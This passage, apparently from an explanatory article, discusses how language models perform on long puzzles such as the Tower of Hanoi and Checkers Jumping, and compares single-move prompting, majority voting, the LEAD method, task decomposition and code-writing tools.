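1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

where k is the required lead. With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about 99.9%. Raising k by one makes a wrong decision roughly 1,000 times rarer, so a task 1,000 times as long needs a lead of only one more vote.

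This calculation depends on mistakes being independent. Meyerson and colleagues tested 10,000 random moves twice and found none that the model got wrong both times. But some moves were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The program therefore discarded very long responses and those in the wrong format, which made it less likely that two votes shared the same mistake.

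The error rate per move also stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, unlike in Apple's experiment. Each call is a small problem of nearly constant size, whereas a model writing one long answer has to continue from everything it has already written. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves, so the result shows reliable execution but is weak evidence about planning. The method also took more than three million calls to produce a solution that a short program prints almost instantly.

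The recursive solution can be divided up too. In a worked example with three disks, *Planning with Transformers* (2026) stores the unfinished steps in a list outside the model. The model replaces the instruction to move three disks from peg 1 to peg 3 with three smaller ones: move two disks to peg 2, move the largest disk to peg 3, then move the two disks onto it. The model receives only one instruction at a time and doesn't need to keep track of the rest.

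### Moves that most votes get wrong

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this holds for the Tower of Hanoi but not for Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles. In Checkers Jumping, n red pieces and n blue pieces stand in a row, with the colors on opposite sides of an empty space, and must swap sides. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 168 for n = 12, fewer than for the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

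The models received the strategy but had no tools. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. In Checkers Jumping, it was nearly always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. When it erred, it usually chose the correct move but miscopied the board, leaving out one red piece from a long row. Transformers have the same trouble copying strings with many repeated tokens.

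Voting makes an error more likely on such a move. If the model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its chance of being right to 23%. Pieces in this puzzle also can't move backwards, so a wrong move may be impossible to repair.

LEAD, the method that Pushkin and Abbé propose, first prompts the model for the next move several times independently and accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they don't, it prompts the model for eight moves in a row, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. A move that the model often gets wrong when it comes first may be easier a step or two into a sequence. Writing further ahead can also expose a contradiction while the model can still correct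 it.

With 11 pieces of each colour, o4-mini solved 14% of puzzles one move at a time, 76% with voting and 100% with LEAD. With 12, the figures were 0%, 16% and 56%. Using LEAD, o4-mini still solved 76% with 13 pieces, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17. LEAD uses a lot of tokens, about 36,000 per move for o4-mini with 13 pieces. It also can't undo a move it has accepted, so if the first votes all agree on a wrong answer, the solution is still ruined.

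### Newer models, with and without tools

Some later models get further without tools. Utsho and colleagues tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and three others on the Tower of Hanoi at increasing levels of difficulty. All six solved the first two levels. At the fourth, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided a complete collapse. GPT-5 Pro failed there, although it did best on some other puzzles. Igbinedion and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up far less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so most of its remaining failures were real mistakes.

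Companies have since released stronger models, so the sizes at which these models failed are not current limits. Even a model that never made a mistake would exceed its maximum output length with enough disks. At ten tokens per move, a twenty-disk solution takes more than ten million tokens, about 80 times the longest output that the models in *Lost in Context* could produce.

The number of disks hardly matters when a model has a tool that runs code. The models that Lawsen tested in 2025 could write a program that solves the puzzle, and a computer can run it for twenty disks and save the moves to a file. The model then has to get a few lines of code right instead of about a million moves, and a person can check that the code works for every number of disks by reading those lines.
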